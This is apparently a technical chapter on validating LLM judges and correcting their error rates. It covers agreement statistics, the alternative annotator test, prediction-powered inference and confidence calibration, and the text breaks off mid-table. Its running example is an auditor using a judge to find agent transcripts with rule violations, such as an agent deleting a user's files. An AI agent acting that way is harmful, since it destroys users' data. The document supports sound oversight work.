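When a judge gives scores, small errors should be penalized less than large ones. Weighted kappa does this with a penalty w, often the square of the difference between the judge's score and the reference score. On a scale from 1 to 5, scoring a 5 as a 4 then gives a penalty of 1, and scoring it as a 1 gives a penalty of 16. Krippendorff's alpha can use a similar penalty and works with any number of raters, which makes it useful when different people label different items.

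Correlation is more common than either measure and easier to misread. Suppose raters give four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Yet the judge never gives an answer the same score as the raters, and if the pass mark is 4, the judge passes two answers while the raters pass one.

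Qian and colleagues validated a second judge, which scored whole legal answers from 1 to 5, by having two annotators rate 20 answers from each of six systems. On the answers from a two-agent system built with CrewAI, the judge's scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.86 and were on average 0.20 points lower. On the answers from a self-correcting system built with LangGraph, the correlation was again 0.86, but the judge's scores were on average 0.75 points lower. The weighted kappa did differ, at 0.85 for CrewAI and 0.78 for LangGraph. The annotators gave the LangGraph answers the highest average of the six systems, while the judge gave them the second lowest. The researchers had selected the answers partly by the judge's own scores, so these averages don't show how the systems rank in general. But anyone using this judge to compare systems would want to know that its offset differed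 between them.

An offset near zero can also mislead. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade solutions to German law exercises out of 100 and compared its marks with the average of three blind reviewers on 45 solutions. The mean offset was only −0.01 points because marks that were too high and too low cancelled out, but the typical error on a single solution was 10.8 points. The correlation was 0.76.

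Whether 10.8 points is a lot depends on how much the reviewers disagreed with each other. Their highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a range across three people is wider than one marker's distance from their average. If marks follow a normal distribution, this spread implies that a fourth reviewer would land roughly 13 points from the average of the other three. By this rough estimate, the judge was about as close to the reviewers' average as another reviewer would have been.

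A measure of correlation and a measure of score difference are easy to report together. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, which tested judges of clinical summaries, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between GPT-o3-mini and human evaluators, with a 95% interval of 0.772 to 0.854, and a median score difference of 0. These figures show that the judge's scores track the human scores with no large constant offset, though the median difference, like the mean, can be 0 even when the judge scores some summaries too high and others too low.

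### Comparing the judge with a second human

A kappa of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what another human would have scored. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual humans also disagree with the majority label, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score. The highest achievable score depends on the task and is usually unknown.

A baseline for how often human raters agree with each other requires at least two raters. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 served as the judge for several tasks, such as deciding whether a clinician's argument had changed a model's diagnosis. One clinician with at least five years' experience checked the verdicts, and every judge reached a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. Precision and recall are more informative than a single agreement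 figure, but we don't know how often a second clinician would have agreed with the first.

*SciIntBench* had three annotators, so agreement between humans can serve as a baseline for the judges. Across the 997 labelled responses, kappa between pairs of humans ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.857 falls inside that range, but it measures agreement with the majority label, which is less noisy than any one person's, so the comparison slightly favours the judge. A fairer comparison pairs each judge with each human, which gave kappas from 0.804 to 0.922 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the whole sample, the judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

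A clinical study from Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), had much less favourable results. The study collected about 3,000 answers from models and clinicians to questions from community health workers. Six clinicians and five AI judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Mean kappa was 0.53 between pairs of AI judges, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician.

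Krippendorff's alpha shows a similar pattern at the group level. It was 0.55 among the six clinicians, 0.50 among the five judges and 0.37 among all eleven. Pooling the groups would not have lowered alpha that much if the judges had been interchangeable with clinicians.

Williams and colleagues also decided in advance to call a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if, with 95% probability, its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the eleven criteria, and a weighted jury of three models met it on five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. The standard applies to average scores, so a judge could meet it and still disagree with the clinicians about individual answers.

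Every judge failed at rating the potential for demographic bias. They gave nearly all answers a perfect score, although clinicians saw bias in some of them.

Newer models or a fuller prompt might give better results, since the researchers deliberately kept their prompt simple. The form of the rubric may also matter. Williams and colleagues contrast their result with that of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched human evaluators on all 34 criteria they examined. HealthBench graders decide yes or no on whether an answer meets specific requirements written for that case, whereas the Rwandan study used general criteria and a five-point scale.

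### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a judge may replace a rater, which comparing kappas by eye doesn't settle. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items.

Suppose raters A, B and C have labelled the same transcripts. For each transcript, the auditor counts how many of B and C agree with the judge and how many agree with A. Whichever of the judge and A has the higher count scores a point, and both score if they tie. If A says "violation" and B, C and the judge all say "no violation", only the judge scores.

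Averaging the points over all transcripts gives two proportions, ρ_judge and ρ_A. A paired t-test then checks whether

ρ_judge > ρ_A − ε.

The auditor repeats this for B and C and corrects for running several tests. The winning rate, ω, is the share of raters for whom the judge passes the test, and the judge passes overall if ω is at least 0.5.

The allowance ε is included because a judge costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. If it scores a point on 75% of items and an expert does so on 90%, the gap of 0.15 is within the 0.2 allowed for experts. Anyone who reports a pass should also report ε.

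Passing the test also doesn't establish that the judge is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. A judge therefore scores lower when it gives the right answer and most raters share a mistake.

The basic version of the test has a serious weakness when violations are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 transcripts contain violations and three raters label all of them perfectly. A judge that never flags anything has a Youden's J of 0, but it ties with each rater on 95 transcripts and loses on only 5. Its proportion is 0.95 against each rater's 1.00. With 100 items, that gap of 0.05 is small enough for the judge to pass against all three raters, even at the strictest allowance of 0.1. An auditor looking for rare violations would need the modified procedure that Calderon and colleagues offer for imbalanced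 labels.

Few validations have enough raters and items to use the test well. Nagl and colleagues applied it to their law judges with five blind reviewers. On solutions that humans wrote, alone or with AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed with a winning rate (ω) of 0.60, and four other judges failed. On solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0. Each reviewer scored only 7 to 21 solutions per test, far below the recommended 50, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate on the human-written solutions ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the passing result a promising direction rather than an established one.

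The original test also requires a stable group of raters who all label the same items, which crowdsourcing rarely provides. Omar and colleagues, three of whom devised the original test, removed that requirement. Their version draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and recalculates alpha. Repeating this on many resampled sets of items shows how much the replacement lowers agreement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and may rise to 0.33, so the mixed panel must have an alpha above 0.67 by a statistically convincing margin.

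This version would reject the judge that never flags a violation. In the example with 5 violations in 100 items, the human panel has an alpha of 1, and replacing one of the three labels on each item with "no violation" lowers it to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each model. The higher figure may be slightly inflated, since trying several prompts makes a pass by chance more likely. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision. The researchers advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2, because the human judgments then share too little signal for a judge to preserve.

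The auditor's two raters, with a third only for disputes, are too few for either version. A third rater would have to label about 100 transcripts in full, which should be drawn at random from the collection. The result would show whether the judge could replace a rater, but not how common violations are.

### What a pooled figure can hide

Everything so far has treated the calibration set as one block. *SciIntBench* reports agreement separately for the five ways in which its requests are worded:

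| Wording of the request | Responses | GPT-5.5 agrees with majority label | Kappa | Fleiss' kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt misconduct | 200 | 87.5% | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Overt | 200 | 93.0% | 0.858 | 0.898 |
| Covert | 197 | 77.7% | 0.545 | 0.657 |
| Most covert | 200 | 96.5% | 0.910 | 0.898 |
| Benign | 200 | 99.0% | 0.870 | 0.839 |

The judge disagreed with the human majority on more than one in five responses to covert requests. The humans found these responses hard too and were unanimous on only 77.2% of them. The two AI judges agreed with each other on 92.4%, so they evidently shared an interpretation that often differed from the human majority's.

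Pooling also raised the overall kappa of 0.857. Together with the overall agreement of 90.8%, this kappa implies a chance agreement of about 36%, which is too low for two labels used at roughly equal rates but is consistent with four. *SciIntBench* uses "compliance" and "refusal" for requests that involve misconduct and a separate pair of labels for benign ones. No rater could confuse the two pairs, because the type of request determines which pair applies. This easy distinction raises the kappas for both judges and humans, so the comparison between them is still valid, but 0.857 overstates how well the judge tells compliance from refusal.

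A pooled figure can also hide poor agreement in one part of a scale. Qian and colleagues validated their 1-to-5 judge on 120 legal answers and found a high pooled correlation (0.846) and weighted kappa (0.845). But both annotators gave a 5 to all nine answers that the judge gave a 4, so exact agreement at that score was 0%. This barely affected the pooled figures because the judge gave 99 of the 120 answers a 1 or a 5, and agreement on those was high.

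The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's main results, because they count any score of 4 or 5 as correct. It would matter to someone who used the same judge to separate good answers from excellent ones. Nine answers are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they show that a score of 4 from this judge needs checking.

The auditor can do the equivalent by breaking down the 300 labelled transcripts by rule type or run length, using the weights. With only five missed violations to divide among the groups, the breakdown can reveal little beyond a gross failure.

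### Why a fixed cut-off doesn't work

Many validations accept a judge if a statistic reaches a set threshold, often a kappa of 0.6. Qian and colleagues registered thresholds of 0.80 for correlation and 0.60 for weighted kappa before they collected the ratings, and their judge met both. But their two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.979 with each other, so a judge at 0.60 would have passed despite agreeing far less closely than a second annotator. The judge's actual weighted kappa of 0.845 was also well below the annotators'. The annotators were collaborators on the project, which may have made their ratings agree more closely than those of independent lawyers would.

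The same bar would have been too high in the Rwandan study. The clinicians' mean kappa with one another was 0.32, so a typical pair of them would have failed. The choice of statistic also matters, since the same clinicians had an alpha of 0.55, perhaps because alpha penalized near misses on the five-point scale less heavily.

Calderon and colleagues, using models that are now old, found that a judge can pass the test with low agreement and fail it with higher agreement. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted pairs of associated words into 16 kinds of relationship and agreed with one another only a third of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of the pairs and passed. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between two conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. Models with similar correlations could also get very different results on the test. Four models scored images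 of skin lesions with correlations between 0.67 and 0.73. The model with the lowest correlation outperformed none of the six human raters under the test, while the model with the highest outperformed all six.

Sampling error makes any cut-off even harder to apply. On 45 solutions, Nagl and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.60 for whether a solution should pass, which is exactly the usual cut-off. If about half of the solutions passed, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so such a judge could easily fall on either side of the cut-off.

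A better requirement would limit the errors that matter for how the judgment will be used, and would include a human baseline from the same items. The lower end of the confidence interval should meet it. The auditor's judge, with a kappa of 0.70, would meet the conventional threshold. But it misses about one violation in five, and possibly more than one in three, so it isn't good enough for finding every transcript in which an agent deleted a user's files. It may still be good enough for estimating how common violations are, provided the estimate accounts for its errors.

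## Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

The auditor can already correct the reported rate by subtracting the false alarms from the judge's flags and adding the violations it missed. The judge flagged 300 of the 2,000 transcripts, a reported rate of 15%. According to the weighted table, about 90 of those flags are false alarms, and the judge missed about 57 violations. The collection therefore contains about 300 − 90 + 57 = 267 violations, a rate of about 13.3%.

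Statisticians have several formulas for this correction. They all give 13.3% on the auditor's data, but they can differ on other samples, and some need far more labels than others for the same precision.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the flagged share, p:

p = (1 − specificity) + J · θ.

Subtracting 1 − specificity from p and dividing by J gives the true share, θ:

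θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula for AI judges and trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect tests. The auditor's judge has a weighted specificity of 0.948 and a weighted sensitivity of 0.788, so J is 0.736. The corrected share is (0.15 + 0.948 − 1) / 0.736, or 13.3%.

The correction lowers the rate here, but it can raise it in other cases. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it above that point, which is about 19.6% for the auditor's judge. If a new version of the agent broke the rules in 30% of its runs, the same judge would flag only about 27% of all runs.

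The formula gives an impossible rate if the auditor forgets the weights. The unweighted table has a sensitivity of 0.955 and a specificity of 0.763, which gives (0.15 + 0.763 − 1) / 0.718, or −12%. A judge with a specificity of 0.763 would flag about 24% of transcripts even if the agent never broke a rule. This judge flagged 15%, so no true rate is compatible with those error rates.

The corrected rate can also fall below zero without anyone having made a mistake, if violations are very rare and the estimated specificity is slightly too low by chance. Lee and colleagues reasonably cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1. But an auditor who reports −12% as "0%" without mentioning the change hides a sign that the error rates don't fit the data.

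### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each can be wrong. A small error in p changes θ by 1/J times as much. A small error in specificity changes it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and one in sensitivity by −θ/J times as much. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its estimate and adding the results gives the variance that Lee and colleagues use:

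Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J².

Here n is the number of transcripts the judge read, m₀ the number of labelled harmless transcripts and m₁ the number of labelled violations. The first term covers random variation in which transcripts were collected. The second covers uncertainty about how often the judge raises false alarms, and the third covers uncertainty about how often it misses violations.

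Running the judge on more transcripts reduces only the first term. Reducing the other two requires human labels. When violations are rare, (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to 0, so uncertainty about specificity matters much more than uncertainty about sensitivity. At a true share of 13.3%, the two factors are 0.75 and 0.018.

This formula assumes that somebody measured specificity on a random sample of harmless transcripts and sensitivity on a separate random sample of violations. The auditor instead drew transcripts by the judge's verdict. Entering the weighted rates and the counts of 190 and 110 would give a margin of ±4.5 points, which is much too wide. The auditor should work with the two groups directly:

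θ = 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.033 = 0.133

Var(θ) ≈ 0.15² × (0.70 × 0.30)/150 + 0.85² × (0.033 × 0.967)/150 ≈ 0.00019.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 1.4 points, and the approximate 95% interval runs from 10.7% to 16.0%. The unflagged transcripts account for more than four-fifths of the variance.

An auditor who treated the judge's verdicts as correct would report 15% with an interval of 13.4% to 16.6%. That interval is narrower only because it leaves out the judge's errors, and the corrected estimate falls just outside it. Judging more transcripts would narrow the interval further without bringing it closer to the true rate.

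The corrected interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough when one group contains only five violations. Combining Wilson intervals for the two groups, a method better suited to small counts, gives about 11.3% to 17.1%. Both intervals describe only these 2,000 transcripts. To make a claim about how the agent behaves in general, the auditor also has to account for chance in which runs were collected. That would widen the bell-curve interval slightly, to about 10.5% to 16.2%.

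Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a judge that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true rates, each with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors roughly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate.

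Another test of the method used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and 10% of the comparisons served as the calibration set. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate two similar models.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels, split equally between the two classes, give an interval narrower than 0.1 when the same judge marks 30% of a very large collection as positive. This isn't a general rule. The corrected rate in their example is exactly 0, so about half of the interval lies below zero, which they cut off. At a higher true rate, the same judge would need considerably more labels. Their formula also gives a width nearer 0.13 than 0.1 for 200 labels.

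### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average verdict on the whole collection and adds the average error on the labelled items:

θ = p + average of (reference label − judge's verdict).

With violations coded as 1 and harmless transcripts as 0, each false alarm is an error of −1 and each missed violation an error of +1. In the weighted table, the errors sum to −90 + 57 = −33, or −1.7% of the collection. Adding that to the reported 15% gives 13.3% again. The same formula works for scores, where the error is the human score minus the judge's.

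PPI is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the labelled items are a random sample or the auditor weights them properly. Forgetting the weights is more dangerous with PPI than with Rogan–Gladen because the mistake is harder to notice. The unweighted sample contains 45 false alarms and 5 missed violations, an average error of −40/300, so PPI would give a corrected rate of 1.7%. That looks plausible for a well-behaved agent, whereas Rogan–Gladen's −12% is clearly impossible.

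Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that plain PPI can give a wider interval than the human labels alone when the judge is inaccurate. Their remedy is a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

θ = θ_labelled + λ · (p − p_labelled).

Here θ_labelled is the share of labelled items that are violations, and p_labelled is the share of labelled items that the judge flagged. If a random sample happens to contain too many flagged transcripts, it probably contains too many violations as well, so the estimate should come down, and λ determines by how much. With λ = 0, the judge's flags don't affect the estimate, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI.

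For a yes/no judge and a large collection, the best λ is the share of violations among flagged transcripts minus the share among unflagged ones. For the auditor's judge, this is 0.70 − 0.033, or 0.67. Replacing an unflagged transcript in the sample with a flagged one adds 0.67 violations on average, but plain PPI corrects as if it added 1, so it overcorrects.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can be rearranged into the same form, with λ equal to 1/J. For the auditor's judge, λ is 1.36, so Rogan–Gladen corrects even more strongly than plain PPI.

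This also explains why every method gives 13.3% on the auditor's data. The weights make the flagged share of the labelled sample exactly 15%, the same as in the collection. The difference p − p_labelled is then zero, so λ has no effect.

The methods give different results with a simple random sample. Suppose the auditor had drawn 300 transcripts at random and 54 were flagged, instead of the expected 45. Raters find violations in 38 of the flagged transcripts and 8 of the others. The table shows each method's estimate from this sample and the usual 95% margin with 300 random labels from this collection.

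| Method | λ in this sample | Estimate | Usual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 15.3% | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.67 | 13.3% | ±2.7 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 12.3% | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.31 | 11.4% | ±3.9 points |

With a random sample, the auditor would do slightly better to ignore the judge than to use Rogan–Gladen.

### The most efficient estimator

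*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the method with the smallest possible variance. Statisticians can derive such a method from the efficient influence function (EIF). The EIF estimator finds the average reference label for each verdict among the labelled items, then weights those averages by each verdict's share of the whole collection. For a yes/no judge, this is the auditor's earlier calculation, 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.033.

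Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples with randomly chosen labels, the EIF estimator and PPI++ with the best λ are equally precise for yes/no verdicts. Plain PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen less precise still, unless the judge makes no errors.

With scores, the EIF estimator can do better than PPI++. PPI++ applies a single λ to the whole scale, so it fits a straight line between the judge's scores and the human ones. The EIF estimator can estimate the average human score separately for each score the judge gives. This would help with a judge like the one for legal answers described earlier, where annotators gave a 5 to every answer the judge scored 4. In Chen and colleagues' simulations where the relationship was far from a straight line, PPI, PPI++ and the EIF estimator all had reliable intervals, but the flexible versions of the EIF estimator had the narrowest.

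The difference between the methods is greatest when J is low. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so an error in the estimated specificity has a larger effect on the corrected rate as J shrinks. If the specificity estimate is 2 points too low and the true rate is 13.3%, the corrected rate would be about 2.4 points too low with the auditor's judge and nearly 9 points too low with a judge whose J is 0.2. When J is close to 0, sampling error can even make the estimated J negative, and the corrected rate then falls as the flagged share rises.

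PPI++ instead relies more on the human labels as J falls, because flagged and unflagged transcripts become more alike and the best λ moves towards 0. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++ and the EIF estimator when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

Their test on real data shows how common this problem could be. They took people's votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. For each pair of models, they used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as the calibration set and repeated the split 1,000 times, aiming for 90% intervals.

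| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | Not comparable | From nearly always to never |
| PPI++ and EIF | 27–30 points | About 90% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval covering most of the range from 0% to 100% is almost no help in telling which model is better. But the narrower intervals don't show that the judges were useful, because with a win rate near 50%, between 41 and 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ removed the judges' bias, but their verdicts seem to have made the estimates no more precise than the human votes alone would.

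Lee and colleagues also compared their method with using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for Rogan–Gladen to have the smaller variance, even at the most favourable true rate, 50%. If both are 0.9, its variance is smaller for true rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena reached the region where Rogan–Gladen has the smaller variance, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

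That comparison applies to Rogan–Gladen but not to every correction, since PPI++ can give a weak judge little weight. Rogan–Gladen remains useful when the share of violations differs between the calibration set and the collection, because it only needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both. If the labeled items are a random sample of the collection, PPI++ or the EIF estimator is the better choice.

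Chen and colleagues show that estimating the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood is as precise as the EIF estimator in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* develops a constrained version of that approach and extends it to judges whose error rates differ between kinds of output.

Researchers who use a judge's labels in a later statistical analysis face a related problem. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with design-based supervised learning (DSL) for fitting a logistic regression, which models how the probability of a label depends on other variables. It used four datasets of fairly short English or German texts. On average, both methods came closer to a reference model than a small set of expert labels alone did. DSL did better overall, but its results varied more between datasets.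 The comparison treated the expert labels as the truth.

### Choosing which transcripts to label

The auditor divided 300 labels equally between flagged and unflagged transcripts, but labeling more of the unflagged ones would have given a more precise estimate. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its true labels, a rule called Neyman allocation. The standard deviation is 0.46 among the flagged transcripts, where 70% are violations, and 0.18 among the others, where 3.3% are. The best split would therefore be about 93 flagged transcripts and 207 unflagged ones, which would reduce the margin of error from ±2.7 points to ±2.5.

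The auditor couldn't have known those figures beforehand, but could have estimated them from a small pilot sample. Lee and colleagues propose a similar procedure for Rogan–Gladen. They start with about ten labelled items from each true class, make a first estimate of the judge's error rates, and then choose the rest so that

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)] · m₁.

For the auditor's judge, this would mean about 2.8 harmless transcripts for every violation. In the paper's simulations, this allocation gave shorter intervals than an equal split. But the auditor can't follow it directly, because nobody knows which transcripts contain violations until someone reads them. It suits a calibration set built from items with known labels.

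Auditors often decide how many transcripts to label as they go. An auditor might label 50, check the interval, label 50 more, and stop once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the sample size was chosen beforehand. If the auditor checks repeatedly, the chance that the final interval misses the true rate can be much higher than 5%.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, AAELI, that allows such stopping. One or more judges read each new item, and the method calculates the probability of selecting it for a human to read too. This probability never falls below a fixed minimum. A random draw then determines whether the item is selected. Each human label is weighted by the inverse of its item's probability of selection, like the auditor's weights of 2 and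 11.3.

To keep the interval valid whenever the audit stops, the method places a series of imaginary bets against every possible value of the true rate. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, so the chance that they ever multiply the starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method excludes a value once the bets against it have multiplied the stake that much. The remaining values form a 95% confidence sequence, which has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the audit. This guarantee depends on the random selection and not on the judges' accuracy, so bad judges only make the audit longer.

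Gao and colleagues prove that the probability of auditing an item should be proportional to how uncertain its human label is, given everything known about the item beforehand. Their method estimates this uncertainty from earlier labels, after an initial phase of auditing every item with equal probability. In simulations it needed about 10% fewer labels than auditing with equal probability throughout. Selecting items on which the judges were undecided did no better than equal probabilities, and selecting items on which the judges disagreed with each other did markedly worse. Judges can all agree on an item that humans find hard, so their disagreement is a poor guide to where human labels are most useful.

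The researchers then measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's preferences on Chatbot Arena, using three cheaper models as judges to guide the audits. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. On news headlines that may contain misinformation, they needed 616 and 742 labels.

These savings are relative to other methods that allow stopping at any time, which need many more human labels than a fixed sample size does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about 62% of the time, and at that rate an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs only about 360 random human labels and no judge. An auditor who can fix the sample size in advance should usually do so. The method also assumes that the human labels contain no errors and that the kind of item doesn't change during the audit.

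### The limit on label savings

Correcting a judge's bias always requires some human labels, and better statistics can reduce that number only so far. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit for yes/no judgments when people label a random sample. They consider every method that gives the right answer on average, and ask how many times as many labels an evaluator would need without the judge to get the same precision. The answer is at most

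1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge makes each label worth at most 1.33 labels. With a correlation of 0.9, it makes each worth at most 5.3. A larger number of judged items can't raise this limit. PPI++ with the best λ comes as close to it as any method can.

The correlation is low when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues find that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Using the judge then saves at most half of the labels.

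Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge grades 95% of its answers correctly. Out of 100 answers, five are wrong, and the judge makes five mistakes. If all five mistakes are false alarms, the judge rejects ten answers, half of which are correct, and each human label combined with the judge's grades is worth at most 1.9 human labels used alone. If the mistakes are split evenly between false alarms and missed errors, each human label is worth at most 1.3. If the judge accepts every answer, including the five wrong ones, it saves no human labels. The judge agrees with the reference labels 95% of the time in all three cases, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge will save labels.

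Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The models they used are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. With yes/no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the factor rose a little and slightly exceeded 2 for one more model, also weaker than the judge. They also note that earlier applications of PPI rarely made the human sample worth more than 1.5 times its size.

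The limit of 2 doesn't apply if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each label worth up to four labels used without the judge. Choosing which items to label strategically, rather than at random, can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the items into groups rarely gave more than a factor of 2 for leading models.

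The auditor's judge is in the more favourable position because it is right about 92.7% of transcripts, while the agent follows the rules in 86.7%. The general limit on how much the judge can reduce the number of labels needed would then be a factor of about 3.6. But the judge's actual correlation with the reference labels is 0.70, so random sampling allows a factor of just under 2. Sampling by the judge's verdict does slightly better, and the auditor's 300 labels give about the same precision as 620 random labels without a judge.

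The saving would shrink if the agent became safer. If only 1% of transcripts contained violations, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would classify 95% of transcripts correctly, which is lower than the 99% in which the agent followed the rules. Most of its flags would be false alarms, and with random sampling it would save only about one label in ten.

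## Calibrating the judge's confidence and deciding which single judgments to accept

The auditor's corrected rate of 13.3% applies to the 2,000 transcripts as a whole and doesn't identify which of the 300 flags are right. An auditor who wants to tell a customer that the agent broke a rule in their session needs to know whether the flag on that customer's transcript is a false alarm.

The auditor knows from the calibration set only that a flag has a 70% chance of being right. To tell which flags are more likely to be right, the auditor needs a value that is higher for the right flags than for the wrong ones.

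### Where a confidence value comes from

The simplest method is to have the judge state a probability with its verdict, but models tend to state high probabilities whatever their accuracy. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gave two multiple-choice tests to eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but judges can be overconfident too. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two chatbot answers. It matched the human majority 72% of the time, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.215.

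Another confidence value comes from the model's token probabilities. Before writing each token (a word or word fragment), a model assigns a probability to every candidate. If "yes" gets 0.90 and "no" gets 0.06 for the verdict token, the confidence in "yes" is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.06), or about 0.94. In *Auditing the Judge*, three models judged their own answers to maths problems, and 68% to 96% of these values, depending on the model and the benchmark, were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. *VERDI* (2026) points out that the token probability can stay near 1.0 even when a judge's written reasoning contradicts its verdict. The paper's remedy is to measure how consistent the two are.

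*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stated confidence is often better calibrated than internal probabilities in models like GPT-4. Jung and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.217 for token probabilities. Because these findings differ, an auditor with access to both measures should test both.

The auditor can also run the judge ten times and count the verdicts, so that seven flags out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. This costs ten times as much and only measures random error. Counting votes among different judges has a similar weakness, since they can all make the same mistake.

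Jung and colleagues prompted the same model five times, each time with five examples of one human annotator's preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. When they assigned the preferences in the examples at random, the ECE still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement seems to have come from varying the prompt and averaging rather than from imitating real people.

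### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts at three levels of confidence, and raters check all of them.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
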